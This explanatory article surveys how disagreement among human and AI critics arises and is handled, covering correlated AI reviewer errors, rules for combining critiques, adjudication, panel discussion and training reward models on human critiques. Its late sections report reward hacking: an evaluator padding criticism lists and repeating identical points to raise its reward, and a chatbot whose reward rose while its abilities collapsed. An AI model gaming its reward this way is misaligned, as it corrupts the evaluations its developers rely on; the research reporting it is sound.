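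Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026) reports that when the models read each other's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but matched human assessments no better. In another experiment, nine models made their own decisions on conference papers. All nine disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2% of the papers when given AI reviews, but on only 5.8% when given the human reviews. This comparison favours the human reviews, because the conference had based its decisions on them. Still, it shows that a whole panel can easily be unanimous and wrong by the standard its designers have chosen.

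Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, including mixing more varied models, pointing out missed weaknesses and discouraging conformity. None both restored independent judgement and improved the panel's scores.

Better models may not remove shared errors either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time. Two models picking at random among three wrong options would agree 33% of the time. Errors were more correlated between models that shared a provider or architecture, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither.

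### Faults that AI critics overlook together

AI reviewers as a group seem to miss some of the same things. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) studied reviews of instruction files, which tell AI coding agents how to work on a software project. Completeness accounted for 24.6% of human comments and 5.4% of AI comments, while formatting accounted for 2.8% of human comments and 19.0% of AI comments. The AI reviewers mostly checked whether a file was well formed, whereas people more often asked whether a rule was missing, out of date or unnecessary.

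The researchers then gave three AI reviewers the same files and the full software project. Out of 1,912 human concerns that experts had confirmed as valid, OpenCode raised 75, Claude 62 and Codex 25. Together the three found at most 8.5%, and less if any of their findings overlapped. The matching was strict, requiring the same concern, in the same direction, with a supporting quotation. No second human reviewer was tested the same way, so the low figure doesn't prove that AI is worse than people. But the difference in topics suggests that more AI reviewers of this kind would miss the same things.

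### Where AI critics differ

Models can also differ greatly, especially in harshness. *Major Revision, Minor Accountability* (Hamroun, 2026) reports on four models that reviewed 200 articles already published in journals such as *Nature* and *Cell*. One model recommended major revision or rejection for 17.5% of them and another for all of them. When the researchers planted one methodological or statistical flaw in each manuscript, detection rates ranged from 17.0% to 60.5%. Differences in harshness don't make the models' errors independent. If one model always gives two points less than another, they still overrate and underrate the same papers.

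In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors of four types in 30 recent papers and tested twelve review systems. The table gives the share of errors that five of the systems found in the astrophysics papers.

| System | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, short prompt | 4.4% | 13.3% | 2.4% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, short prompt | 9.3% | 55.8% | 32.5% | 48.8% |
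| GPT-5.5, short prompt | 22.2% | 80.0% | 73.8% | 66.7% |
| Claude Code with tools, long prompt | 26.7% | 91.1% | 71.4% | 55.6% |
| Skepthical | 46.7% | 80.0% | 73.8% | 82.2% |

With the same short prompt, GPT-5.5 did better than the other models on every type of error. The weaker models may therefore have found little that GPT-5.5 missed, and might add almost nothing to a panel. Detection rates by type don't show whether this is true, because two systems with the same rate may have found different individual errors.

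Tools gave systems more distinctive strengths. Claude Code, which runs on Claude Opus 4.7, wrote small programs to check the papers' arithmetic and found 91.1% of the numerical errors. Opus 4.7 found 79.1% with the same long prompt but no tools. Skepthical, a system built by the same researchers, retrieves the papers a manuscript cites and checks the manuscript's claims against them. It found nearly twice as many citation errors as any other system.

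Looking something up can correct a shared error that comes from missing information. In the garden-shed example, adding an eleventh annotator with the same outdated knowledge would not help, but an annotator who checked the current rule would find the mistake. The benefit depends on what the other critics already know. On machine-learning papers, where Zubeldia and colleagues think the models know the literature better, Skepthical found 53.3% of the citation errors, while GPT-5.5 and Claude with the long prompt found 58% to 60%.

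## Ways to combine critiques that differ

Verdicts and individual criticisms need different rules for combining them. A developer who has three critiques of the same AI answer can average the verdicts into one score. The developer also needs to turn the three lists of criticisms into something a model can learn from, but criticisms such as "the date is wrong" and "the tone is cold" can't be averaged.

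### Combining verdicts

Suppose three annotators score an answer 2, 7 and 8 out of 10. The mean is 5.7 and the median, or middle score, is 7. If the 2 was a mistake, the median is the better summary because it doesn't depend on how low the lowest score is. But if that annotator noticed a dangerous error, the median hides the warning. The median also loses some information even when every annotator is careful. With bell-shaped scores, the median of three scores is only about as precise as the mean of 2.2 scores.

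Combining critiques doesn't by itself correct for strictness, so an answer that happens to go to three strict annotators will be judged too harshly. *Calibration with confidence* (MacKay, Kenna and colleagues, 2017) corrects panel scores for each assessor's standards and confidence. The correction needs answers that several people have scored, because an annotator who saw only poor answers will have a low average without being strict.

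Reviewers differ in strictness, but correcting for this gains little at a conference. In an experiment with mock grant evaluations, Gallo and Schmaling (2022), in *Peer review*, found that a reviewer's general leniency predicted the scores they gave. In the 2014 NeurIPS data, leniency accounted for 0.24 of a total variance of 2.79, so removing it perfectly would raise the reliability of one score only from 0.46 to 0.50. A conference also has too few reviews per person to measure leniency well. Reviewers' personal opinions of single papers had a variance of 1.27, so an estimate of leniency from six reviews has an error variance of at least 1.27 / 6 = 0.21, almost as large as the variance in leniency itself. The error in this estimate is negligible for an annotator who has scored 300 answers.

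Reviewers also weigh criteria differently. Noothigattu, Shah and Procaccia (2018), in *Loss Functions, Axioms, and Peer Review*, give the example of a few reviewers who reject a very novel paper for its thin experiments, although most of their field would have welcomed it. Their remedy is to learn one rule from everybody's reviews. Each review supplies a set of criteria scores, such as novelty and technical quality, and an overall score. A program then looks for the function f that minimises

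sum over all reviews of |overall score − f(criteria scores)|

on the condition that a work with higher scores on every criterion never gets a lower overall score. The output of f then replaces each reviewer's own overall score.

When reviewers agree on the criteria scores, f returns the median of their overall scores. If five reviewers all score an answer 5 for correctness and 2 for clarity, but give it overall scores of 2, 4, 4, 4 and 5, then f assigns it an overall score of 4.

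Using absolute differences discourages exaggeration. Suppose two annotators give an answer 5 and a third thinks it deserves 3. With a mean, the third can pull the result from 4.3 to 3.7 by reporting 1 instead of 3. The median stays at 5 either way. Noothigattu and colleagues examined a large family of ways to add up the differences and proved that only the sum of absolute differences meets three conditions. It respects unanimous scores, it never ranks a paper below one with worse scores, and it gives reviewers no reason to misreport. The proof assumes that everyone reviews every paper and agrees on the criteria scores, which doesn't happen in practice. *No Agreement Without Loss* (2022) reports that modified versions of the first two conditions can still hold for some loss functions, but the protection against misreporting does not carry over.

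On 9,197 reviews from IJCAI 2017, an AI conference, the learned rule would have selected 79.2% of the papers the conference accepted. Without an independent measure of quality, nobody can say whether the rule's selection was better than the conference's.

Writing such a rule by hand is difficult too. The organisers of another AI conference, AAAI 2013, wanted exciting papers with some flaws rather than safe ones. They told reviewers to strongly accept any paper that scored 5 or 6 out of 6 on one criterion and did not score 1 on any other. Noothigattu and colleagues point out that a dull paper could qualify just by being clearly written, and that many reviewers ignored the instruction. A learned rule avoids such accidents but copies the community's priorities, including bad ones, so if most annotators overvalue polish, f will give it too much weight.

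### Combining items: one example under four rules

In Gusev's data for ICLR 2026, three reviews of a paper contain 21.6 items on average, or 19.9 after merging repeats. The published averages imply that 18.4 of these came from only one reviewer each, and that the other 1.5 came from two or all three reviewers.

Suppose that 15% of the items are wrong, whether or not a second reviewer repeated them. The table shows what four rules would keep.

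| Rule | Items kept | Valid | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything (the union) | 19.9 | 16.9 | 3.0 |
| Keep items that at least two reviewers raised | 1.5 | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| Keep the two reviews with the closest verdicts | 13.8 | 11.7 | 2.1 |
| Have one expert judge every item | 17.7 | 16.2 | 1.5 |

The last row assumes an expert who rejects half of the wrong items and 4% of the valid ones. If experts err independently, these rates would produce about the level of agreement on correctness that Kim and colleagues found between pairs of scientists.

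The union of the critiques keeps every point, including the critics' misreadings, and it can contain contradictory requests. It suits settings where someone will check the items later.

Keeping only the issues that at least two reviewers raise removes nearly all the wrong ones, but also more than 90% of the valid ones. Adding reviewers helps less than one might expect. In the NeurIPS 2021 experiment, where most papers had seven or eight reviewers across the two committees, Liu and colleagues found that 81% of issues were raised by only one reviewer.

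The loss might be worth it if repeated criticisms were more often right. Liu and colleagues tested this by having a language model check criticisms against the papers. It confirmed criticisms raised by both committees no more often than the others, and found that the papers contradicted them just as often. The comparison may understate how often repeated criticisms were right, because the model read the final versions of the papers, and authors are probably most likely to add a missing experiment when several reviewers ask for it. Still, the result doesn't support treating repetition as a good test of correctness.

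Area chairs already seem to apply a less strict version of the two-mention rule. Liu and colleagues compared the reviews with the notes in which area chairs explained their decisions. Reviewers raised an average of 18 issues per committee, while a note contained about four claims.

| How many reviewers raised the issue | Share that reached the area chair's note |
|---|---|
| One | 5.7% |
| Two | 27.1% |
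| Three or more | 56.5% |

Among issues repeated equally often, those that the paper contradicted were about as likely to appear in the note as those that held up. The chairs may have had good reasons to favour repeated issues, which could be more important on average. But a developer who asks a senior annotator to summarise several critiques should expect a summary of the points the critics shared, including mistaken ones.

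The two-mention rule also works badly when critics share a source. By the same calculation, it would keep 2.6 items per paper from the ICLR 2027 reviews instead of 1.5. AI-written text may account for some of the increase.

Keeping only the critics with the closest verdicts resembles NVIDIA's filter for HelpSteer3. In the example, this rule removes 6.1 items that only the dissenting reviewer raised. At the general error rate, 5.2 of these are valid and 0.9 are wrong. Even if the dissenter were wrong twice as often, 4.3 would be valid and 1.8 wrong. A reviewer's score is a poor guide to the quality of their individual criticisms, since a low score can come from misreading the work or from noticing a serious error that the others missed.

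### Estimating judges' accuracy and the true labels together

If several people vote on whether a criticism is valid, a simple majority treats them all as equally reliable. The *Dawid–Skene method* gives more weight to better judges, even when no one knows in advance which judges are better. According to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), Dawid and Skene proposed it in 1979 to work out patients' true responses from recorded answers.

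Suppose 80% of criticisms are valid. Judge A accepts 90% of the valid ones and rejects 90% of the invalid ones. Judges B and C also accept 90% of the valid ones, but they let most things through and reject only 20% of the invalid ones. Now A rejects a criticism that B and C accept. The method compares how likely this pattern of votes is in each case:

valid: 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.065

invalid: 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.115

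The probability that the criticism is invalid is 0.115 / (0.065 + 0.115) = 64%, although the majority accepted it.

In practice, nobody knows the judges' error rates, so the method estimates them using two steps, which *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets out. Starting from provisional labels, such as the majority verdicts, it first estimates how often each judge makes each kind of mistake. It then uses those error rates to recalculate the probability of each label, as in the example. It repeats both steps with the updated labels until the numbers stop changing.

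Estimating judges' error rates from their votes alone requires at least as many independent vote frequencies as unknowns. With two judges and a yes-or-no question, there are five unknowns (the share of valid criticisms and two error rates per judge) but only three independent frequencies. With three judges, there are seven of each. A developer with only two judges therefore needs some labels from another source. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026), for example, combined the labels of two AI classifiers and used 400 human labels as a starting point.

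The method also assumes that judges err independently once the true label is fixed. If B and C consult the same AI system, it will count one opinion as two and may mistake their shared errors for accuracy. Another simplification is that every item is equally hard. An extension called GLAD drops this assumption and sets the chance that a judge is right to

1 / (1 + e^(−ability × easiness))

A judge with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time on an item with an easiness of 1, but only 55% of the time when the easiness is 0.1, which is close to guessing.

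None of this works directly on ordinary critiques, because a reviewer who doesn't mention a fault hasn't necessarily rejected the criticism. They may have checked the point and found nothing wrong, but it's far more likely that they never considered it. Suppose another reviewer would repeat a given valid criticism 8.5% of the time, as the ICLR figures suggest, and a given wrong one 2% of the time. If a criticism starts with an 85% chance of being valid, that chance falls only to 83% when two other reviewers don't mention it. One explicit rejection from the expert in the table would lower it to 31%.

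Counting a critic's silence as rejection would make nearly every criticism look false. *Doubly Robust Crowdsourcing* (2019) uses a version of the model that treats labels workers didn't give as missing and adds up only the votes cast. To use this method on critiques, a developer must show each item to several judges and ask each for a verdict.

### Adjudication

Adjudication collects these explicit votes. The following procedure draws mainly on the work of Kim and colleagues.

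1. Split every critique into items. A program can do this at scale. *ActReview* (2026) split the reviews of 15,819 papers into single criticisms and matched about 40,000 of them to the part of the authors' reply that answered each one. Such replies are useful to a judge, because they often identify the passage that a reviewer overlooked.
2. Merge duplicates, but keep a record of who raised each item. A strict matching rule is safer here, because merging two different complaints loses one of them, while a missed duplicate only costs a little extra time.
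3. Ask experts who didn't write the critiques whether each criticism is correct. Hide who raised it and how many others agreed.
4. Ask how important it is, but only if the expert considers it correct. For a correct criticism of at least some importance, Kim and colleagues also asked whether the evidence was sufficient.
5. Where experts differ, record each judgement. An item that one expert calls important and another calls minor should keep both labels, which will be common, since second experts gave a different answer about importance two times in five.

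Rating a whole critique is no substitute for judging each of its points. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023) reports that people who rated the quality of the same review disagreed 28% to 32% of the time, about as often as reviewers disagree about papers. An overall rating also doesn't show which points to keep, because a critique with six good points and one serious misreading gets a single number.

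Judging a criticism is easier than finding it because someone has already done the searching. A reviewer has to notice, among dozens of possible faults, that a paper's experiment lacks a control group, whereas a judge given that criticism knows where to look and what would settle the matter. In the rice example, neither annotator mentioned the danger of leaving rice out overnight, but either could probably have confirmed it in a minute with a food-safety website.

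AI models show a similar gap. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the scientists in Kim and colleagues' study 87.9% of the time on whether a criticism was correct, slightly more often than a second scientist did. When it reviewed papers itself, with a limit of five items per paper, it raised only 39% of the human criticisms that two scientists had approved.

The 87.9% figure is less impressive than it looks, because a judge that accepted every criticism would have agreed with the scientists about 89% of the time. The published agreement figures imply that the scientists rejected only about 11% of the criticisms. The hard part of adjudication is rejecting criticisms that are plausible but wrong. Even a scientist rejects only about half of the wrong ones, according to the estimate behind the table.

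Developers can make such lenience harder by requiring evidence. Liu and colleagues let their checking model call a criticism false only if the model quoted at least eight consecutive words from the paper as counterevidence and a program confirmed that the words were there. To accept a complaint that something was missing, the model had to search the paper for at least three terms and find nothing. The team tested this with 25 sentences from a paper, each rewritten as a complaint that the paper left the point out. The model had to reject each complaint for that paper and accept it for an unrelated one, and it was right in 48 of 50 cases. Complaints about missing content are the easiest to check this way, but a search can't show whether a step in a proof follows.

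The main drawback of adjudication is the expert time it takes. The scientists in Kim and colleagues' study spent 469 hours judging 2,960 items, 908 of them twice. That is about 7.3 minutes for each of the 3,868 judgements, including the time to read the papers and write comments. At that rate, one expert would need about 2.4 hours for the 20 items in the ICLR example, and two experts would need nearly five hours in total. The real figures would be somewhat higher, because each scientist in the study spread the reading time over about 35 items per paper.

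Short AI answers take less time to read, but there are many more of them. If judging each item took two minutes, six items for each of 40,000 answers would take 8,000 hours. A faster plan is to adjudicate a random sample, use it to measure how often an AI judge wrongly accepts or rejects criticisms, and reserve the experts for items that would change the verdict.

### Whether discussion helps

Letting critics talk to each other seems like a cheaper remedy for disagreement. Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017), in *Your comments are meaner than your score*, tested this with 42 experienced NIH grant reviewers. They divided the reviewers into four panels, which assessed applications from the same pool of 25. Three assigned reviewers scored each application before their panel met. The panel then discussed the better-scoring half of its applications, the assigned reviewers announced their final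 scores, and the other members scored privately.

The table shows Krippendorff's alpha within panels, averaged over the four, and between panels.

| Scores | Within panels | Between panels |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned reviewers, before discussion | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| Assigned reviewers, after discussion | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Whole panel, after discussion | 0.67 | −0.05 |

Discussion produced strong agreement within each panel, but different panels reached different results. One application, under the pseudonym Abel, received preliminary averages of 2.0, 2.7 and 3.3 from three panels, on a scale where 1 is best and 9 is worst. After discussion, the panels' final scores were equivalent to 2.0, 2.9 and 5.0.

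Some of the agreement within panels comes from the rules, under which the other members are expected to stay within the range of the assigned reviewers' final scores or announce that they are leaving it. *Laughter and the Chair* (Pier, Raclaw and colleagues, 2019) likewise describes panel members' scores as anchored to the scores the assigned reviewers declare publicly. The increase from 0.09 to 0.55 is therefore the better measure of the effect of discussion itself.

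The decline in agreement between panels is less certain. Final scores exist only for the better half of the applications, and agreement tends to be lower when applications are similar in quality. Even before discussion, alpha for individual reviewers was 0.08 over all the applications and −0.09 over those that the panels went on to discuss. A fairer test uses only the 12 applications that at least two panels discussed. For these, the average gap between the highest and lowest panel scores widened from 0.7 to 1.3 points, a change of borderline statistical significance. Discussion may have increased disagreement between panels, and there is no sign that it reduced it. A Finnish study by Fogelholm and colleagues, in which two panels reviewed the same 65 applications, also found that discussion did not make reviewers' assessments more reliable.

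The meeting recordings suggest a reason. The researchers found 71 moments when reviewers justified their own scores or challenged someone else's. In one, a reviewer said he had been too harsh and improved his score from 5 to 3 after a colleague listed the application's strengths. Through such exchanges, each panel can develop its own idea of what a 3 means, and the outcome may depend on who speaks persuasively.

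Reviewers can also change the score without changing their reasons. *NIH peer review* reports that, in NIH data, only 43% of the assigned reviewers who changed their overall score after discussion also changed any of their criterion scores. Discussion also seldom changes the final decision. Some of the studies cited in *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* estimate that it moves only 10% to 13% of proposals across the funding line.

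Developers who let annotators talk until they agree should expect the same problem. Three annotators who settle on a 7 have produced one label, and three others might settle on a different score. To find out, the developer needs a second group that has had no contact with the first. Discussion is more promising for questions of fact, where one annotator can show another the sentence they missed. Recording everyone's critique and verdict before the discussion preserves what they thought independently.

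### Feedback, training and checklists

Another approach is to make critics more alike before they write. Hesselberg and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 42 reviewers at the Norwegian health foundation. One group received two personal reports that compared their scores with those of the whole committee. The other received one general report showing only the number of proposals and the committee's distribution of scores.

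Personal feedback made no detectable difference to agreement on scores compared with a general report. The average gap between two reviewers of the same proposal fell from 2.2 to 1.9 points out of 10 with personal feedback and from 2.0 to 1.8 with the general report. Since every reviewer received a report, the trial can't show whether feedback caused the improvement in both groups. Agreement on whether a proposal was eligible rose only in the group with the general report, which Hesselberg and colleagues suspect is an artefact.

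This result fits the NeurIPS figures on leniency, because the personal reports showed reviewers whether they scored higher or lower than others, but not how to interpret a proposal or weigh the criteria. Reviewers had also finished 70% of their work, on average, by the time they received the second report.

Hesselberg and colleagues contrast their trial with an earlier one by Sattler and colleagues, in which participants matched ready-made descriptions to points on the scale and never read a proposal. An 11-minute training video appeared to work very well in that study, with reliability of 0.89 with the video and 0.61 with written information alone. Training can evidently teach people what the points on a scale mean, but the study didn't test whether they would then agree on the score for a particular proposal.

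Liu and colleagues tried to align what reviewers look at rather than how they score. They used past reviews to derive a checklist of 100 questions, such as whether a paper compares its method with suitable alternatives, and a language model filled it in for each paper. Twenty participants then ranked papers with and without the completed checklist. The share of pairs they ordered differently from the NeurIPS reviewers fell from 48%, which is close to chance, to 22% with the checklist. The test used only six papers and measured agreement with earlier reviewers, who could have been wrong.

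Liu and colleagues also used AI reviewers to simulate larger committees. For NeurIPS papers, the checklist reduced the error of a three-member committee by 58%, but a committee of about ten did just as well without the checklist, because everyone who uses a checklist shares whatever bias it introduces. A checklist is therefore most useful when only a few annotators review each answer, and it should let them report faults that aren't on it.

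### The case for keeping critiques separate

Merging critiques can destroy information even when each critique is valid. Suppose one annotator finds a medical answer too technical for a patient, and another finds it too vague for a nurse. Each critique implies a clear revision. Merged, they become an instruction to simplify the language and add technical detail, and averaging the verdicts gives a judgment that neither annotator holds.

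Separate critiques also keep each verdict with its reasons. Once a developer has pooled the items and averaged the scores, nobody can tell which faults led to the low score. Pooling is also hard to undo. A developer who later builds a system for nurses can go back to the nurse's critique only if someone kept it.

Writing about peer review, Hesselberg and colleagues similarly quote Reinhart's view that disagreement is desirable when it comes from different points of view or different emphasis on the criteria. Following Bailar, they add that high agreement among reviewers chosen for complementary expertise might even be a cause for concern. A narrower panel would miss some criticisms, as Kim and colleagues' data illustrate. Three AI reviewers together raised issues with 83% of the targets in a human review, but made only 46% of the same criticisms.

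The argument doesn't justify keeping errors. If the "too vague" annotator overlooked a paragraph of dosages, the complaint reflects a misreading rather than a nurse's point of view. Separate critiques also leave the reader to resolve their contradictions. It makes sense to check the facts in each critique first, then keep the differences that remain.

### Matching the rule to the disagreement

Before choosing a rule for combining critiques, a developer can ask what would settle each claim. Liu and colleagues had a language model label every claim by what could settle it: the paper itself, other literature, the outside world, or nothing. Of the 7,747 claims they later checked, 71% were concrete claims that the paper could settle, such as a missing comparison. Another 23% were evaluations, such as a judgement that the work is incremental.

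The best way to combine reports of factual faults is to pool them all and check each one. A single annotator who correctly reports that a dose is ten times too high should outweigh any number who didn't mention it. The check should use a source or a test wherever one exists, because several judges can share the same outdated belief. A confirmed error of that size should also change the verdict, even if the other annotators gave the answer high scores.

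Annotators who agree on the facts may still disagree about how much a fault matters. For example, they may agree that an answer about leftover rice omits reheating, but differ on how serious the omission is. The developer can ask several people to rate its importance and take the median, or learn the trade-off between criteria from many reviews, as Noothigattu and colleagues did. Both methods reflect the typical priorities of the people asked, so the result depends on whom the developer asks. The spread of the ratings is also worth keeping, because it distinguishes a fault that everyone calls moderate from one that half the judges call fatal and half call trivial.

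For matters of taste, such as whether a story should end on a sad note, there may be no correct answer. The Dawid–Skene method would be a mistake here, because it would treat people with a minority taste as inaccurate and give them less weight. A label such as "60% preferred the sad ending" is more accurate than "the sad ending is better", and the critiques from both sides can stay as they are. This kind of label is a poor fit for factual disputes, because reporting that two in five annotators think the rice is unsafe leaves open a question that food-safety guidance can answer.

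## Training an AI evaluator on human critiques

Developers usually train generative reward models without human critiques. The model compares two answers and earns a reward if it picks the one that people preferred, whatever its critique contains. In 2026, several teams added a reward for the critique itself, which they judged mainly by comparing it with human annotators' critiques. Disagreement between annotators therefore affects what the evaluator learns as well as how it scores on tests.

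### Why verdicts alone teach too little

An evaluator that chooses between two answers is often right for bad reasons. Suppose it examines 60 of 100 comparisons carefully and gets 54 right. It decides the other 40 by which answer looks tidier, which is no better than guessing, and gets 20 right. If every correct choice is rewarded, 20 of the 74 rewards (27%) reinforce a bad critique. In mathematics, a guess is almost never the right number, so a correct answer is much better evidence of sound reasoning.

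GRPO, the usual training algorithm, has the evaluator write several critiques of the same comparison, often eight, and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. If all of them reach the right verdict, they earn the same reward, so training doesn't favor the best critique over the worst.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, tracked how an evaluator's critiques change when training rewards only the verdict. Before training, the evaluator gave 25% of the reasons that human annotators had given. After training, it gave 21%, and on creative writing the share fell from 24% to 17%. Its critiques also became emptier, with the share of its reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rising from 18% to 62%. This second result is more convincing because identifying one-sided praise doesn't require a human critique for comparison.

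Evaluators with almost equally accurate verdicts can also differ in how well they work as a reward. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the same chatbot against two evaluators that picked the right answer in 74.1% and 74.7% of their test comparisons. The chatbot improved with the first evaluator, but with the second its scores on tests of mathematics, coding and general ability collapsed while its reward kept rising. The second evaluator's reasons failed to match the reference reasons in 59% of its correct verdicts, compared with 40% for the first. Two evaluators are too few to prove that the poorer reasons caused the collapse, but the accuracy of the verdicts would not have predicted it.

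### Imitation and the early critic models

The simplest way to use human critiques is to train a model to write similar ones. Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI did this for critiques of summaries in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). The model's critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed.

Two years later, McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, used reinforcement learning to train a model to critique code. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, contractors inserted bugs into programs and described them, so the team knew at least one fault that a good critique should mention. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases, although the model also reported bugs that didn't exist. Planting faults avoids part of the problem of incomplete references, but it is harder to plant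 a clear-cut fault in a letter of condolence than in a program.

### RM-NLHF: a bonus for matching a human critique

In January 2026, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba published RM-NLHF, which rewards an evaluator for giving the same main reasons as a human annotator. RM-NLHF scores each critique in three steps.

1. A scoring model, GPT-5 mini, picks out the core arguments in the evaluator's critique and in the human one. An argument is core if it could justify the choice on its own. If the human critique names a fatal error, such as a harmful statement, only that error counts as a reference argument.
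2. The scoring model counts the matches and calculates F1, which combines precision and recall. A match must give the same reason, about the same answer, in the same direction.
3. The evaluator earns 0 for a wrong verdict and 1 for a right one. It earns a bonus on top if the verdict is right and F1 is above 0.5.

Most preference data has no human critiques. Of the 164,062 comparisons in the main training set, 36,255 came with one. Giving the bonus only on those comparisons, and rewarding only the verdict on the rest, worked worse than ignoring the critiques altogether. The team therefore trained a second model to predict the reward from the question, the two answers and the evaluator's critique. They kept updating this model as the evaluator trained, because the evaluator's way of writing changed. In an experiment that hid half of the human critiques, the predictions worked about as well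 as the critiques themselves.

The evaluator learned to exploit the reward. When the team used recall instead of F1, the evaluator wrote longer and longer lists of criticisms, which raised its reward but lowered its benchmark scores. With F1, it learned after long training to repeat identical criticisms, so the scoring model now gives zero to any critique that makes the same point several times.

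To test whether similarity to a human critique is a good stand-in for quality, Wang and colleagues labelled 49 critiques by hand as correct or incorrect. When asked directly whether each critique was correct, Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the hand labels in only 73% of cases and GPT-5 mini in 49%. When the models instead compared each critique's core arguments with those of the human critique, agreement rose to 92% and 86%. The team chose GPT-5 mini for training because it is cheaper.

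The 86% accuracy is 42 correct judgments out of 49, a sample so small that the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 73% to 93%. It is also unclear how much better this is than a trivial rule. Another model, GPT-4o mini, agreed with the labels in only 27% of cases when asked directly, far less often than a coin toss would. It probably approved nearly every critique, while most of the 49 were bad. If so, rejecting every critique would have been right about 73% of the time.

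The main evidence for the method is an ablation, an experiment that removes one component and keeps the rest. Wang and colleagues report an average accuracy over seven benchmarks of 0.648 with the critique reward and 0.616 without it. However, the seven scores behind the first figure average 0.634, so the gain is 1.9 percentage points rather than 3.2. This correction also reduces the apparent benefit of withholding the bonus from wrong verdicts, from 2.0 points to 0.6. The evaluator still did better with the critique reward on all seven benchmarks.

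### How many correct verdicts rest on flawed critiques

Wang and colleagues justify their method by claiming that even the best models give flawed critiques with 20% to 30% of their correct verdicts. The figure was 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44% for a small specialised evaluator. They counted a critique as flawed only because it differed too much from the human one, so some of these critiques may have been valid.

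The 49 labelled examples give a rough idea of how many. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did the matching for these figures, disagreed with the hand labels on four of them, or 8%. If every such error was a good critique that it rejected, the 26% would drop to about 18%. The true error rate could be as high as 19%, which might leave only about 7%.

Lai and colleagues measured nearly the same thing and got a much lower figure. On HelpSteer3 comparisons, they found that when Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the correct verdict, its reasons failed to match the reference 12% of the time. Their reference combined several annotators' reviews, and they checked only whether the critique captured the main reasons, with no explicit penalty for additional ones. A newer Gemini model wrote the references and did the matching, which could have favoured Gemini 2.5 Pro, although GPT-5 in its reasoning mode also scored 12%. The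 test sets may not have been identical. Even so, a figure that halves under a different reference and matching rule can't be measuring bad reasoning alone.

It also matters whose critique served as the reference in RM-NLHF. The HelpSteer3 data from Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA include up to three annotators' reasons for each preference. The Alibaba team refers only to the human critiques in HelpSteer3, without saying whether it used one annotator's critique or combined them all. If it used only one, the evaluator is more likely to miss the bonus for a valid point that only another annotator raised. Combining them gives the evaluator more points to match but also more to cover.

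### EnGRICH: a checklist learned from many critiques

EnGRICH, which Li and colleagues published in October 2026, scores the evaluator against a checklist instead of a human critique. Its training data contain 60,000 comparisons, 12,000 of which have human critiques. Those critiques come from the data the RM-NLHF team released, so it is equally unclear who wrote them.

A large model first turns each human critique into a short list of key points. A helper model then learns to write such a list from the question and the two answers alone, without seeing the critique. It may list one to five points, each a specific claim about one of the answers, such as "Response B's multiplication result is wrong". A second component, the verifier, marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect, depending on whether the evaluator's critique makes it, leaves it out or contradicts it. If m, u and e are the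 numbers of points with each mark, the score is

q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

The score q is an F1 score in which a contradicted point lowers both precision and recall, while a missing point lowers only recall. If a critique matches three points and misses two, q is 6/8 = 0.75. If it contradicts those two instead, q is 6/10 = 0.60. A correct verdict scores 1 + q/2, and a wrong one scores 0.

The helper keeps learning while the evaluator trains. When a comparison has a human critique, the helper gets a higher reward if its checklist ranks the evaluator's critiques in the same order as the checklist derived from the human critique. For the other 48,000 comparisons, it gets a higher reward if its checklist gives higher scores to critiques with the right verdict.

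The checklist has another use when all eight of the evaluator's attempts end in the wrong verdict. The evaluator would normally learn nothing from comparing these attempts, because they all get the same reward. EnGRICH shows the evaluator one of its failed critiques with the marked checklist, but not the right verdict, and lets it try again. If the new verdict is right, the new critique replaces the old one.

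A single annotator's omission does less harm because the evaluator is never compared directly with one annotator's critique. If annotators often object to unsafe storage advice, the helper may put that point on the checklist even for a comparison whose annotator overlooked it. The second model in RM-NLHF can have a similar effect where no human critique exists. It is trained to minimise squared error, so its predictions should tend towards the average bonus. If one annotator in five would have given the evaluator's reason, the predicted bonus should be about a fifth of the full one.

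### Scoring a valid but different critique

Suppose the evaluator compares the answer about leftover rice with a better one. Annotator A preferred the better answer because the other allows two weeks in the fridge, which is far too long, and says nothing about reheating. To compare the methods, assume that both use A's two points as their reference and count them as core arguments. The evaluator picks the right answer every time, but its reasons vary.

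| The evaluator's critique | Recall | F1 | RM-NLHF bonus | EnGRICH score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's two points | 1 | 1 | Yes | 1 |
| The danger of cooling rice overnight, and the false claim about freezing | 0 | 0 | No | 0 |
| "The other answer has neater formatting" | 0 | 0 | No | 0 |
| One of A's points and the danger of overnight cooling | 0.5 | 0.5 | No | 0.67 |
| A's two points and four other valid faults | 1 | 0.5 | No | 1 |
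| A's two points and four invented faults | 1 | 0.5 | No | 1 |

The critique in the second row is arguably better than A's because it names the most dangerous advice in the answer, yet both methods give it the same score as a remark about formatting. EnGRICH instructs the verifier to mark a point as missing if the critique gives "a different reason". With GRPO, missing a bonus that other critiques of the same comparison earn is in effect a penalty, because the valid but different critique falls below the average and training makes it less likely.

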